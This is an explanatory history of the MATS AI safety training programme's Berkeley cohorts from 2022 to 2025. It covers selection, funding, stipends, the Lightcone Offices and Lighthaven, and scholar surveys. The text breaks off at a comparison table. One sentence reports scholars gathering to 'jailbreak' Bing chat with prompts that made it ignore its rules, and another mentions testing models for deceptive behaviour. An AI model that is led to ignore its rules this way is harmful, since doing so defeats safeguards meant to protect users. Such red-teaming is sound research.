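# MATS in Berkeley: the in-person research cohorts and their offices, 2022 to 2025

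## What MATS is and why it brought scholars to Berkeley

The ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (MATS) trains people who want to research AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It pairs each participant, or scholar, with an established researcher, or mentor, for a project of eight to ten weeks. The programme began in late 2021 at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a Stanford University group that works on threats to humanity's survival, and was called SERI MATS until 2023. Since summer 2022 it has run two cohorts a year. Most scholars have spent the main part of the programme in Berkeley, California, where MATS houses them and gives them desks in a shared office.

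### How the programme works

Mentors choose the scholars, while MATS staff decide which researchers to support as mentors and how many places each one gets. Applicants apply to a particular mentor and answer questions written by that mentor, some of which take days. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show how far they had got. In winter 2023-24, 15% of 429 applicants won a place, and rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%, according to the cohort retrospective by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues at MATS. They accept that such selective admission discourages some promising people, but argue that mentors have little time to give and that most of the programme's value probably comes from a few exceptional scholars.

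A scholar can expect at least one hour a week with the mentor, plus messages in between. In winter 2023-24, the median scholar reported two hours of contact a week and the average was three, so most of a 40-hour week passes without the mentor. MATS fills some of that time with seminars, workshops and its own coaches. Until autumn 2023, the coaching team, called Scholar Support, did not share what scholars told it with their mentors. Rocket, Gil and colleagues explain in the retrospective on summer 2023 that mentors also judge whether a scholar should continue, which gives scholars a reason to hide their problems from them. The next cohort instead had "research managers", who checked in with scholars every week and reported their progress and obstacles to the mentor.

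The programme has three phases, and only the middle one has regularly taken place in Berkeley.

The training phase is remote. The winter 2022-23 cohort studied for six weeks, at 10 to 20 hours a week. In summer 2023 scholars followed a general course on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but about a quarter attended none of the discussion groups, probably because many mentors had set their own reading. MATS dropped the general course for winter 2023-24 and moved the discussions into the Berkeley weeks. Nanda kept a separate month of remote training and also used it to select scholars. That winter 30 people entered it and 10 went on to Berkeley.

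The research phase is the full-time part, in which scholars work on their projects, submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. This phase lasted eight weeks at first and later ten, both within the 90 days that visitors from visa-waiver countries may spend in the United States. In the optional extension phase, selected scholars continue more independently, by default in London, though some stay in Berkeley or work remotely. MATS lengthened this phase from about two months in early 2023 to six to twelve months in 2025.

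### The case for a shared site

In April 2022, when they opened applications for the second cohort, the founders explained their reasoning in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022). They argued that many people could become alignment researchers, and that ordinary obstacles held them back more than a lack of talent. Such people knew no one who might mentor them, had no peers to discuss research with, and lacked either the savings or the appetite for risk to attempt a new career unpaid.

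The argument for bringing scholars to one place rested on contact with peers, since stipends and mentorship can be provided remotely. In their announcement, Kidd and colleagues said they believed that a community whose members shared housing and offices could be "extremely beneficial for the development of new ideas". They reported promising collaborations at the office and housing they had provided for the first cohort, in winter 2021-22. This is thin evidence, because it comes from a recruitment notice that named no projects, and the first cohort had only about six scholars. That figure comes from subtracting the next three cohorts from the 155 scholars MATS had counted by October 2023, and it assumes nobody took part twice.

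Applicants in 2022 had to pass a two-week trial with their mentor before MATS confirmed their eight weeks in Berkeley. A commenter named electroswing pointed out that the programme was meant to help people with a low tolerance for risk, yet a student who failed the trial would have lost the summer. Electroswing suggested shorter trials with several mentors, or a guaranteed fallback project.

Later announcements gave fuller reasons for a common site. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* compared the programme with independent remote research and listed what scholars gain from sharing an office, meals and housing: easy access to future collaborators, a better understanding of other people's research agendas, and a social network in the field.

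### Why Berkeley

Those arguments would support a shared house in any city. Berkeley's advantage was the number of AI safety researchers already there. ES and Vaidehi, two members of the local effective altruism community (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), described the scene in a guide for newcomers in summer 2022. Five groups matter most for the history of MATS:

- Redwood Research, a non-profit with about 30 staff in 2022, does technical safety research and has supervised MATS scholars.
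- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest organisations in the field and is known for theoretical work on aligning very capable AI.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.
- Lightcone Infrastructure runs the internet forum LessWrong and in 2022 also ran the Lightcone Offices, a shared workplace for people working on existential risk.
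- Constellation, an office that Redwood Research then operated, hosted staff from several organisations, MIRI among them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had offices across the bay in San Francisco.

It was hard for a newcomer to move to Berkeley and join in without help. Both shared offices were selective, and ES and Vaidehi told readers they were unlikely to get access. A single room within a 15-minute walk of downtown, where both offices stood, cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, and young people fairly commonly shared bedrooms. A programme that arranged office space, housing and introductions removed most of these difficulties.

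The concentration also had drawbacks. The guide described a community in which some people worked long hours and weekends, most were white and male, and nearly everyone prioritized the long-term future. Kidd and colleagues wanted MATS to support varied research agendas so that they would not all fail for the same reason. Housing every scholar in one close-knit scene could work against that aim, a possibility the 2022 announcement did not discuss.

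### The cohorts from 2022 to 2025

The table lists the dates of each cohort's research phase. The dates for summer 2022, winter 2022-23 and the three cohorts from summer 2024 on come from advance announcements.

| Cohort | Research phase | Scholars | Mentors | In person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 25 July to 16 September 2022 | 31 | 7 | not stated |
| Winter 2022-23 | 3 January to 24 February 2023 | 58 | 17 | not stated |
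| Summer 2023 | 10 July to 1 September 2023 | 60 | 15 | 50 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 8 January to 15 March 2024 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 58, some for only part of the time |
| Summer 2024 | 17 June to 23 August 2024 | about 90 | 40 | not stated |
| Winter 2024-25 | 6 January to 14 March 2025 | about 80 to 90 | not stated | not stated |
| Summer 2025 | 16 June to 22 August 2025 | 98 | 57 | not stated |

The figures in the first two rows come from MATS's cohort pages for summer 2022 and winter 2022-23 and from the application notices, including *SERI MATS Program* for the second winter. The 2023 and 2023-24 figures are from the two retrospectives. The later one gives 20 mentors in its summary but lists 23 by name in its main text. Four of the 23 belonged to a single team from New York University, and counting that team as one mentor would give 20, but Rocket and colleagues don't explain the difference.

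The summer 2024 headcounts come from *Cody Rushing*, a MATS alumni profile. The winter 2024-25 figure is the least certain. *MATS mentor selection* says the organisers expected to accept 80 scholars, while 87 prospective mentors had asked for a total of 223 scholars. DMANET's *MATS Summer 2025 Applications Open* (2025), a mailing-list copy of a MATS advertisement, put the previous two cohorts at roughly 80 to 90 scholars each. MATS reports 98 scholars and 57 mentors for summer 2025. Some of those scholars may have worked in London, since the DMANET notice lists both Berkeley and London as sites, whereas *Apply to MATS 8.0*, for the same cohort, lists only Berkeley.

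From summer 2022 to summer 2025, the number of scholars roughly tripled and the number of mentors grew eightfold, so the average number of scholars per mentor fell from more than four to less than two.

### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation based in San Francisco, funded every cohort up to winter 2024-25. In November 2021 it gave $195,000 for the first cohort to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research groups and ran MATS jointly with the Stanford initiative. It gave BERI just over $1 million for summer 2022. For the third cohort, in winter 2022-23, it gave $2.05 million to BERI and another $1.54 million to AI Safety Support, the charity that paid scholars' stipends in later cohorts.

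Open Philanthropy's funding fell by more than half for summer 2023, although the cohort was about the same size. It gave about $429,000 to BERI and $1.24 million to AI Safety Support. MATS described itself as short of funds that summer and again the following winter, when it could not admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $2.64 million for MATS. It separately gave AI Safety Support about $733,000 for the winter cohort. Rocket and colleagues wrote that they could not have run that winter's programme without its donors, who they said also included DALHAP Investments and contributors on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

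MATS became an independent non-profit with the summer 2024 cohort, and grants then went to it directly. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $3.38 million for the summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts, and $2.32 million for research projects in the winter cohort. AI Safety Support received $2.38 million from Open Philanthropy (2024) over the same period. By September 2024 the shortage had eased, and *Apply to MATS 7.0* said that money no longer limited the coming winter's programme. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records a further $245,000 for a London extension in 2023, which brings the total for the grants to about $18.2 million. The grant descriptions do not separate rent and housing from staff and other costs, so they do not show what the Berkeley sites cost.

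### Stipends

Scholars receive their stipends from outside MATS. In 2022 the offer was $6,000 for the training phase and $16,000 for the eight weeks in Berkeley, or $50 an hour for full-time work. The Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker in the field, had agreed to pay for the second of the two cohorts on those terms. The rate fell to $40 an hour in summer 2023 and to $30 in winter 2023-24, when the stipend was $12,000 for ten weeks.

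The organisers based the last stipend cut on a survey of alumni. On average, former scholars said they would have taken part for $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. Without that group, the average was $21.79. A rate of $30 would have satisfied 85% of those surveyed, and Rocket and colleagues estimate that it let MATS accept about 18 more scholars. That estimate appears to count only stipends. Paying the other 45 scholars $4,000 less each saves $180,000, which would cover about 15 more stipends but not the additional scholars' housing or office space.

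Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's main weakness is that it could not reach anyone whom a low stipend had kept away. They had heard of one such person. Alumni also answered knowing what the programme had been worth to them, and some explained their low figures by pointing to the free housing, office and food. The Berkeley arrangements therefore helped make the lower pay acceptable. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the stipend as $12,000 for summer 2024, and *Apply to MATS 8.0* gives the same sum for summer 2025, although the shortage that had prompted the cut was over by then.

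### How MATS measures satisfaction

Much of the evidence on how well these arrangements worked comes from MATS's surveys of its own scholars and mentors. MATS often reports the results as a net promoter score. Respondents rate how likely they are to recommend something from 1 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. Answers of 7 or 8 count only towards the total. If six of ten scholars answer 9 or 10, three answer 7 or 8 and one answers 5, the score is 60 minus 10, or +50. If all ten answer 8, the score is zero, even though all of them are fairly pleased.

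In winter 2023-24, scholars gave the programme an overall net promoter score of +74, with an average rating of 9.2, and mentors gave it +37, with an average of 8.2. There were so few mentors, about 20, that one of them changing a rating from 6 to 7 would raise their score by five points. Rocket and colleagues suspected that one mentor's rating of 2 was unrelated to the quality of the programme.

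## The Lightcone Offices, 2022 to March 2023

The evidence about the summer 2022 and winter 2022-23 cohorts comes mostly from scholars' recollections and from the people who ran the Lightcone Offices, where at least the summer cohort worked. The hosts gave MATS extra space for free, but within months they had come to doubt that they should be helping the field grow at all.

### The building and its costs

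Lightcone Infrastructure opened the offices in August 2021, in rooms rented from the co-working company WeWork, to find out whether people would use a shared office. WeWork let the team open within three weeks, while an ordinary lease would have taken longer to sign and committed them for one to two years. For that flexibility, they paid about 1.5 times as much rent as they needed to, according to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, 2023).

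Three organisations had their main office there: FAR AI, which does technical safety research; AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop; and a start-up called Encultured. Roughly 100 people had more or less permanent access. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and people who came only for parties.

Rent cost about $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000, and contractors $5,000, for a total of $110,000. Habryka guessed that his staff's time cost another $75,000 a year. The annual total was just under $1.4 million, of which about $280,000 was the premium on the rent.

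### How the offices took in MATS

Pace, who ran the offices with Habryka, later described spending a couple of weeks adding a second floor for a MATS cohort, furnishing it and designing the interior. He also hired another person for the support team, and he closed the extra space when the demand ended. MATS paid him nothing for this, and he treated it as part of his job at Lightcone, which wanted to support mentorship in AI alignment. The programme therefore cost more than the grants Open Philanthropy made for it in 2022, since Lightcone and its own funders paid for part of it. Lightcone first charged MATS at its next site.

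Pace did not say which cohort he meant, but it was almost certainly summer 2022. One scholar from that summer, who worked with the independent researcher John Wentworth, recalled eating lunch and dinner at Lightcone every day. Another mentioned being there "over the summer during SERI MATS" in a comment on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. The first cohort had about six scholars, so it would not have needed a second floor.

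It is unclear where the winter 2022-23 cohort worked. *SERI MATS Program*, the notice that recruited the cohort, lists Lightcone Infrastructure among the programme's supporters but gives no address. Before Pace announced the closure in January 2023, he checked that it would not disrupt MATS mentorships, so at least some people connected with the programme were probably still using the building. But Wentworth's scholar mentioned "the new SERI MATS offices" in advice to later participants, which suggests that the winter cohort had its own rooms. These could have been in the same WeWork building or elsewhere.

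### Scholar life

Wentworth's scholar thought the shared meals were among the best parts of the summer. Researchers were always around, and the scholar found that joining whichever conversation Wentworth was in worked well. The scholar guessed that lunch and dinner accounted for at least 15% of the programme's value, though this was hard to quantify. Later, at a talk in Edinburgh, the scholar ran into several people they had first met at Lightcone.

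The same scholar found that the social life interfered with work. Most of the early events ran late, the team met at ten each morning, and the scholar needed more than ten hours of sleep. The scholar estimated that three weeks of tiredness took away perhaps a fifth of the value of Wentworth's workshops, and the habit of staying up late continued after the parties stopped. This is one person with an unusual need for sleep, but the case shows how housing people inside a busy social scene could hinder the research the programme was meant to help.

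*a noob goes to the seri mats presentations*, a visitor's account, describes the end of a summer programme. The year must be 2022, because the offices had closed by the following summer. Scholars presented their projects for most of a day. The visitor had been reading alignment papers at home but could not follow most of the technical talks, and struggled even to write down questions. A friend's talk on strategy was easier. Afterwards people played Go while someone improvised on the piano, and then everyone went to a party. The visitor and two friends walked from the party to the Lightcone office, and returned there the next morning to eat leftover pizza and pack a suitcase.

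In a recruitment notice, SERI MATS said that scholars in the winter cohort ran their own study groups on linear algebra, learning theory and mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a neural network compute). They also gave short talks every week and attended workshops on technical writing, research strategy and tools for automating research. They gathered in the office to "jailbreak" Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing chat, by finding prompts that made it ignore its rules. Outside work, they drove to Yosemite, visited San Francisco and went to meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten.

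MATS scholars with the same mentor usually shared an office room, but staff tried to place them in different accommodation so that they would get to know people with other research interests. Ryan Kidd, one of the founders, described this arrangement in May 2023, so it probably applied to the winter cohort. No account confirms it for the summer before.

Scholars spoke well of the programme overall. In his MATS alumni profile, Johannes Treutlein credits the summer 2022 programme with giving him a mentor, a talented cohort, a large network of researchers and an office in Berkeley. The commenter who had spent that summer at Lightcone reported learning about alignment more than three times as fast as before, because there were many other researchers to talk to. Thomas Larsen, who took part in both cohorts, gives the same factor of three in a testimonial published by MATS. The two statements are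 so alike that they may come from one person. Both compare MATS with studying without other alignment researchers nearby, which is a weak baseline, and Larsen says he had been teaching himself a branch of mathematics mainly because he liked it.

### Research in the offices

Pace named work on shard theory as one of the few cases in which people at the offices had really invested in one another. Shard theory is the hypothesis that an AI system's values form during training as many partial goals, or "shards", rather than one overall goal. Each shard forms because it leads to reward in certain situations, and it becomes active when similar situations arise. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed the idea, were both listed as mentors for the winter cohort.

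Turner's scholars that winter helped develop a method for steering language models, which MATS lists among the cohort's results. The researchers give a model two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the numbers that each produces inside the network. They subtract the second set from the first and add the difference while the model is writing something else. This shifts the text towards the first prompt, here giving it a more positive tone, without retraining the model. A scholar who worked on the first version, which used GPT-2-XL, told Turner that his team had helped her break into AI safety. According to Pace's remark, shard theory work took place in the Lightcone Offices, but no source gives the location of the scholars' steering experiments.

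### The closure

On 26 January 2023, about three weeks after the winter cohort had arrived in Berkeley, Pace told members on the internal messaging system that the offices would close. The last day would be Friday 24 March, with a goodbye party. Lightcone had planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel it was renovating, but Habryka had decided to close it outright instead. Lightcone was also giving up the "Lighthouses", where visitors could book a room for up to three weeks.

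Before the announcement, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other members for about 45 minutes each. He concluded that eight weeks' notice would let the organisations make new plans and would not disrupt any MATS mentorships. This is consistent with the MATS schedule, since the winter cohort's time in Berkeley was due to end on 24 February, a month before the offices closed. Only scholars who stayed on for an extension could have lost their desks, and there is no report that any did. Members could also take over their rooms from WeWork for $1,000 to $6,000 a month. After Habryka and Pace published their reasons, a commenter said they understood that the resident organisations had already raised money for a new office.

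### What the hosts thought had gone wrong

Only Pace criticised MATS by name. He complained that the offices invested a great deal in people before anyone knew them well, and said that many scholars had come for two and a half months. He would have preferred to invite people to a four-day workshop, think through problems with them, and choose a smaller number of the best for further investment. He wanted to replace the office with something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers. He argued that an office commits its hosts to providing a basic service and then keeping out of the way, which leaves little room to experiment.

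Pace also thought that members had not done much to help each other grow, and that few new projects had come from collaborations in the building, except among people who already knew each other well. If that is right, it counts against the founders' main argument for a shared site. But Pace was describing the members as a whole, and his exceptions included the shard theory teams. Neither he nor MATS had counted the collaborations.

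By October 2022, Habryka had begun to doubt that the people the offices served, in effective altruism and AI alignment, were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had always assumed that they were, and that this made the offices valuable. The next month, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruism and was later convicted of fraud. Habryka saw the scandal as a product of habits common in the community, including a loose attitude to honesty. He also believed that people worried about AI had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had thereby sped up the technology they feared. He reasoned that if the community was doing harm, so was an office that helped it grow more or less indiscriminately.

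He also worried that since Lightcone's offices and Constellation had opened, the community's inner circles had become more important and more stressful, even for someone as well connected as he was. He regretted giving in to social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward. Pace said that for the past year he had mostly let in people with good standing in the community, and that he no longer trusted that standing as a sign of good work or good motives.

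Habryka also reported that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that several had thought better after getting away from it. Of everything he wrote, this is the most relevant to MATS, which flew people to Berkeley to join that environment, though he was not criticising the programme. He did not know whether these researchers had become more productive, and he suspected that some of his own gloom came from watching a community he loved become more professional.

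### The replies

Some commenters thought that Habryka and Pace had shown too little connection between the offices and the harms they described. One said that they had listed only possible bad effects, which is likely to lead to the wrong answer about almost anything, and that some projects could be worthwhile even if the community as a whole was not. A long-standing user of the offices blamed the problem with status on free desks, arguing that they attract more people than there is room for, so the hosts must turn many away and members then compete for approval. This user recommended charging for space, even if grants covered most of the price.

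One commenter put the cost of the offices at $185,000 a month and wondered whether they had been too expensive for the good they did. Another used the same figure to compare them with a programme in Europe. If 30 people worked in the offices full time and would have lost a third of their output without them, this commenter argued, the offices added the equivalent of ten full-time researchers. The commenter claimed that the same money could provide pay, housing and desks for 50 people in Europe who would otherwise not be doing such work at all.

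The figure of $185,000 is too high. It seems to include the $75,000 of staff time as a monthly cost, but Habryka gave it as a yearly one. On the commenter's assumptions, the correct total of about $116,000 a month would pay for 31 people in Europe. The European option would still come out ahead by three to one, but that result depends heavily on the guess that 30 people used the offices full time. If all the roughly 100 people with regular access had benefited equally, the offices would have come out slightly ahead.

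A member of the Lightcone team, apparently Pace, answered that cost had played little part in the decision and that Open Philanthropy would probably have kept paying. He doubted that money alone could turn 50 newcomers into useful researchers, and gave MATS as his example. Its scholars had been encouraged to write good LessWrong posts, but only a few had written great ones. He guessed that much stricter selection would save a lot of money and keep 80% of the value. LessWrong posts are a narrow measure of a research programme, particularly for scholars who were working on academic papers.

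MATS also believes that a few exceptional scholars account for most of its value, so the disagreement is really about how soon anyone can identify them. Pace thought four days of close contact would help a lot. Kidd wrote that even two months was sometimes too short to identify the most promising researchers, which was one reason for offering an extension. MATS had mentors' judgements from before and after the research phase that could have helped settle the question, but neither side cited any.

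Kidd made that remark for MATS in May 2023, in a post called *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. The post responds to three complaints then common about programmes trying to expand the field quickly. Two of them overlap with Habryka's worries, though the post does not mention Lightcone.

The first complaint was that there were too few jobs for the people such programmes trained. Kidd replied that some alumni were creating jobs. Three had already started teams or organisations that were taking on researchers, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He expected more employers and funders to enter the field, and counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more work relevant to alignment there.

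The second was that training people in AI safety also supplies staff to the companies that are making AI more powerful. Kidd answered that the median scholar was already a graduate student in a technical subject and would probably have worked in AI anyway. He also estimated that one additional safety researcher was worth five to ten additional researchers working to make AI more powerful. Even if a cohort sent five people into such work, which he thought very unlikely, the harm would cancel out the benefit of one scholar at most. His estimate assumes that those five would be average researchers. Habryka had doubted this, because he suspected that people who spend their days thinking about very advanced AI are much better than average at building it. In that case, a handful of them could do more damage than Kidd allowed.

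The third complaint was that newcomers would adopt their mentors' opinions without examining them. Kidd pointed out that scholars spent far more time with one another than with their mentors, and that several had changed mentors when their interests shifted. Each scholar's research plan had to explain which danger from AI the project addressed and how it would help. MATS also invited speakers who disagreed with each other. These measures exposed scholars to a wider range of opinions, but the scholars were still together in a small part of Berkeley, and Kidd did not discuss whether some might think better elsewhere.

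## An office beside Constellation, then the Lighthaven campus, 2023 to 2024

After the Lightcone Offices closed in March 2023, most scholars in the summer 2023 MATS cohort worked in an office next to Constellation, close to established researchers. Scholars in the following winter's cohort lived and worked together at Lighthaven, a campus Lightcone had converted from the Rose Garden Inn. MATS surveyed both cohorts, which allows a rough comparison of the two sites.

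### Summer 2023: next door to Constellation

Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) write in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that the advantage of the summer office was easy access for mentors and seminar speakers who worked at Constellation. They do not say how often mentors came.

MATS held 23 seminars that summer, 11 in person, 11 remote and one in both formats. Scholars rated the in-person talks 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale. If the format made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.0088). But Rocket and colleagues point out that the format depended partly on which researchers lived in the Bay Area, and that scholars chose which talks to attend. With only 11 talks of each kind, a few popular local speakers could account for much of the gap. The result is also better evidence for the benefit of being in Berkeley than of being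 next to Constellation, since a speaker who lived nearby could have visited an office elsewhere in the city.

Average attendance was low, and MATS decided that 23 seminars had been too many. It held 12 with guest speakers the next winter. Six of the 11 winter speakers had also spoken in the summer, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who spoke twice. So moving away from Constellation did not cut scholars off from these researchers, though it is unclear how many of the winter talks were in person.

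### Paying for space

Some of the summer scholars lived at Lighthaven, where Lightcone was just finishing renovations. This time MATS paid, and Pace wrote that it was spending well over $100,000 to use two and a half buildings for two months, equal to at least 23% of the $429,000 that Open Philanthropy gave BERI for the summer programme. MATS's later account mentions scholars living in only one building. Pace seems to have been writing before the scholars arrived, so the plan may have changed, or MATS may have used the other space for something else.

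Pace was answering someone who seemed to think that donations to Lightcone mostly supported MATS. He explained that Lightcone used to treat its resources and those of the groups around it as more or less one pool, and lent its venue for free. It now wanted to trade with those groups instead, he said, because prices help large numbers of people work out what a service is worth. A long-standing user of the old offices had recommended a similar policy.

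Lightcone also had less money. FTX's charitable fund had been one of its main backers, and Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal it published in late 2024. Pace did not give this as a reason for charging, but it would have made free hosting hard to continue.

### The campus

Lightcone bought the hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Habryka had committed to the project before FTX collapsed, when money was easier to raise. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, lent the money at 5% interest, or about $1 million a year.

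In 2023 Habryka estimated that the campus would cost about $1.15 million a year to run, if the property gained 5% in value annually. He compared this with the $1.2 million a year Lightcone had been paying WeWork for two floors in summer 2022. The two floors had 14,000 square feet, while the campus had 20,000 indoors and another 20,000 outdoors. A commenter who had been looking for an office in Berkeley thought WeWork was an expensive benchmark. An ordinary lease on 20,000 square feet would have cost $780,000 to $900,000 a year before negotiation, though without WeWork's services. Habryka's estimate turned out to be low. He had allowed $700,000 for upkeep, but in 2024 Lightcone spent about $1.6 million on upkeep, staff, taxes and improvements.

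In 2024, Lightcone charged organisations it already knew the midpoint between the most their organisers said they would pay and what Lightcone estimated hosting them would add to its costs. Organisers willing to pay $200,000 for a stay that added $100,000 to Lightcone's costs would pay $150,000. It is not clear whether Lightcone priced MATS's winter stay this way. The campus earned about $1.8 million that year against $2.6 million in costs, including interest, so Lightcone Infrastructure still relied on donors for the remaining $800,000. MATS probably benefited from some of that money, though much less directly than when Pace furnished a floor for it at no charge.

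Doubts had led Habryka to close the earlier office, but he still thought newcomers to alignment learned much better with their peers and mentors physically present. He hoped many people would pass through the campus on short programmes and that Lightcone would invite a few of them to stay. He did not want a desk there to become a mark of status, as he feared had happened before.

He designed the campus for conversations among two to six people. It has many nooks, indoors and out, that hold about eight people at most, so bigger groups tend to break up. MATS first used the whole property in winter 2023-24, as both office and housing. It had six detached buildings, an outdoor event space and a large library, which scholars shared with Lightcone's staff and a few independent researchers.

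### What scholars and mentors thought of it

MATS worried that scholars who slept and worked in a former hotel would find it hard to stop working, or that the place would feel too informal. At the end of the programme, 44 of 56 scholars said their work-life balance had been appropriate, while 8 said they had worked too much and 4 too little. 47 said the balance between "cozy" and professional was right, 8 wanted a more professional office and one wanted a cosier one.

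Rocket and colleagues found these answers reassuring, and on the whole they are. They add that in the first week fewer scholars were concerned about work-life balance than in the previous cohort, but a week is too short to notice the strain of living at the office. By the end, one in seven reported too much work. One scholar realised in conversations with a research manager that they were almost constantly short of sleep, as one of Wentworth's scholars had been in summer 2022. Another enjoyed having people around all the time but sometimes found it "a little bit much".

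Mentors were less pleased. One complained that there were too few meeting rooms, and described talking to scholars on a couch in a public area with no table. A second liked the venue but got less done there than at places such as Constellation, mostly because people interrupted them more often in the shared space. A third called it comfortable and good for informal conversation, but "not great for work". A fourth liked the calm. MATS had asked mentors about their needs beforehand, and said it would have found private rooms for the first two if they had raised the problem during the programme.

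Four comments are a small sample, but the complaints fit the campus's design. Its many nooks suit chance encounters more than private research meetings. Of the people MATS quotes, only the second mentor compared Lighthaven with Constellation from having worked in both, and that comparison was with Constellation itself, not the scholars' office next to it.

The median scholar said the office accounted for a "significant portion" of the programme's value, the same rating they gave mentorship. They said seminars, workshops and contacts outside MATS each accounted for a small portion. But when Rocket and colleagues compared the answers with surveys of alumni, Lighthaven scholars did not rate their office as noticeably more important than earlier scholars had rated theirs. Rocket and colleagues caution that the question asked about the office relative to the rest of the programme, so the answers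 would not reflect a better office if everything else had improved too. Many scholars had also never worked in an office before and had nothing to compare it with.

Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of scholars, while roughly three in ten chose the other scholars. This is some support for bringing people together, but it does not show whether they needed a campus.

### Ten weeks at Lighthaven

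Some mentors were not in Berkeley and met their scholars remotely each week. One scholar's remote mentor had only 20 to 30 minutes a week for them towards the end. In such cases, the research managers were the scholars' main source of on-site support. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after a manager passed on the scholars' feedback.

Of the 56 scholars who completed the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The median scholar thought the meetings had added ten productive hours over the ten weeks, and would have wanted $1,000 to give them up. The median mentor estimated a gain of four hours but put the value at $3,000. These estimates are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, so they are better evidence that people appreciated the help than of how much it achieved.

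MATS also ran weekly discussion groups for seven weeks on questions such as how hard alignment is and what AI companies are doing. The median scholar attended four. More than half wanted fewer, partly because the reading and discussion could take half a day when deadlines were close. One scholar valued the groups mainly because random assignment led to conversations with scholars they would not otherwise have met.

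As in earlier cohorts, scholars gave short "lightning talks" every week. At the closing symposium, each scholar had ten minutes to speak, and researchers from around the Bay Area attended. Earlier cohorts had held the symposium in one day, with talks in two rooms at once. In winter 2023-24, MATS spread it over two days so that people did not have to choose between talks, and interpretability talks filled the first day. That week scholars also played "PowerPoint Karaoke", in which they presented someone else's slides.

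Scholars organised music nights, film nights, an origami evening, games of Dungeons & Dragons and a hike. MATS arranged outings for minority groups, including women, people of colour, LGBTQ+ scholars, religious scholars, and those older or younger than most. A community manager helped with conflicts, distress and referrals to doctors or therapists. Two-thirds of scholars met the manager only once, and the median scholar gained no productive hours from this support, but a few relied on it heavily. One said the manager had noticed they were overworked and told them to take a break.

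### Meeting the local groups

In summer 2023 MATS arranged dinners with members of Constellation and of FAR Labs, a shared office run by FAR AI. FAR AI had lost its rooms when the Lightcone Offices closed. There were also three parties that many local researchers attended, and a career fair with 12 organisations and independent researchers. Berkeley had many AI safety groups, but some important ones were elsewhere. MATS knew of no one in Berkeley who could represent Google DeepMind, Apollo Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI, so it left them out of the survey that asked scholars whom they wanted to meet.

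The next winter MATS held another career fair. The 23 scholars who answered a survey beforehand were most interested in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One commenter found this worrying and suspected that most scholars could do more good at government institutes, independent evaluation groups or new organisations. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and said he was biased, replied that the companies' alignment teams did useful work and were good places for early-career researchers to learn.

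Scholars gave their highest ratings that winter to EA Global: Bay Area, an effective altruism conference that MATS did not organise. They were less satisfied with a lunch at FAR Labs, because too few office members came for the number of scholars. The Constellation dinner had the same problem to a lesser extent, but scholars rated it about one point higher than the summer dinner. Rocket and colleagues think this was because Constellation hosted the winter dinner, whereas the summer one was in MATS's own office and drew fewer Constellation members per scholar. People from Constellation's own programmes also attended in the winter, which may have helped.

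Scholars in the summer office were next door to Constellation, but they enjoyed the dinner less than the cohort that had to travel there. Being close made visits easy but did not get scholars inside, and a well-attended evening in Constellation's office seems to have been more valuable than being nearby. This counts against the view that the summer office had the better location, but the dinner was only one event, and its rating does not cover casual meetings during the summer.

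At the start and end of each programme, MATS asked scholars how many AI safety professionals they would feel comfortable asking for advice. The median increase was 4.5 in the summer and 5 in the winter. For possible collaborators, the summer retrospective gives an average increase of 5 in its summary and 6 in its main text, and the median increase in the winter was 5. Scholars could not see their earlier answers, and a few reported fewer contacts at the end than at the start. MATS left out of its charts the answer of one summer scholar who went from zero to 999 and explained that they now felt able to message anyone.

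The half-contact difference between the cohorts could easily be due to chance, since each had about 60 people and individual answers varied widely (the standard deviation in the summer was 6.2). The winter cohort also had ten weeks instead of eight, and gained slightly fewer contacts per week.

Remote scholars gained fewer contacts than those in Berkeley, which Rocket and colleagues take as evidence that the networking events helped. The difference is reasonable evidence that being in Berkeley helped, but it can't separate the effect of the events from that of shared meals, housing and desks, because remote scholars missed all of these and the contacts counted include other scholars. Only five people were fully remote that winter, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having jobs or families that kept them at home.

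### What else changed between the cohorts

MATS also changed much of the rest of the programme to try to improve it, so comparing the cohorts at the two sites is not a fair test of the sites themselves.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Main office | Next to Constellation | Lighthaven |
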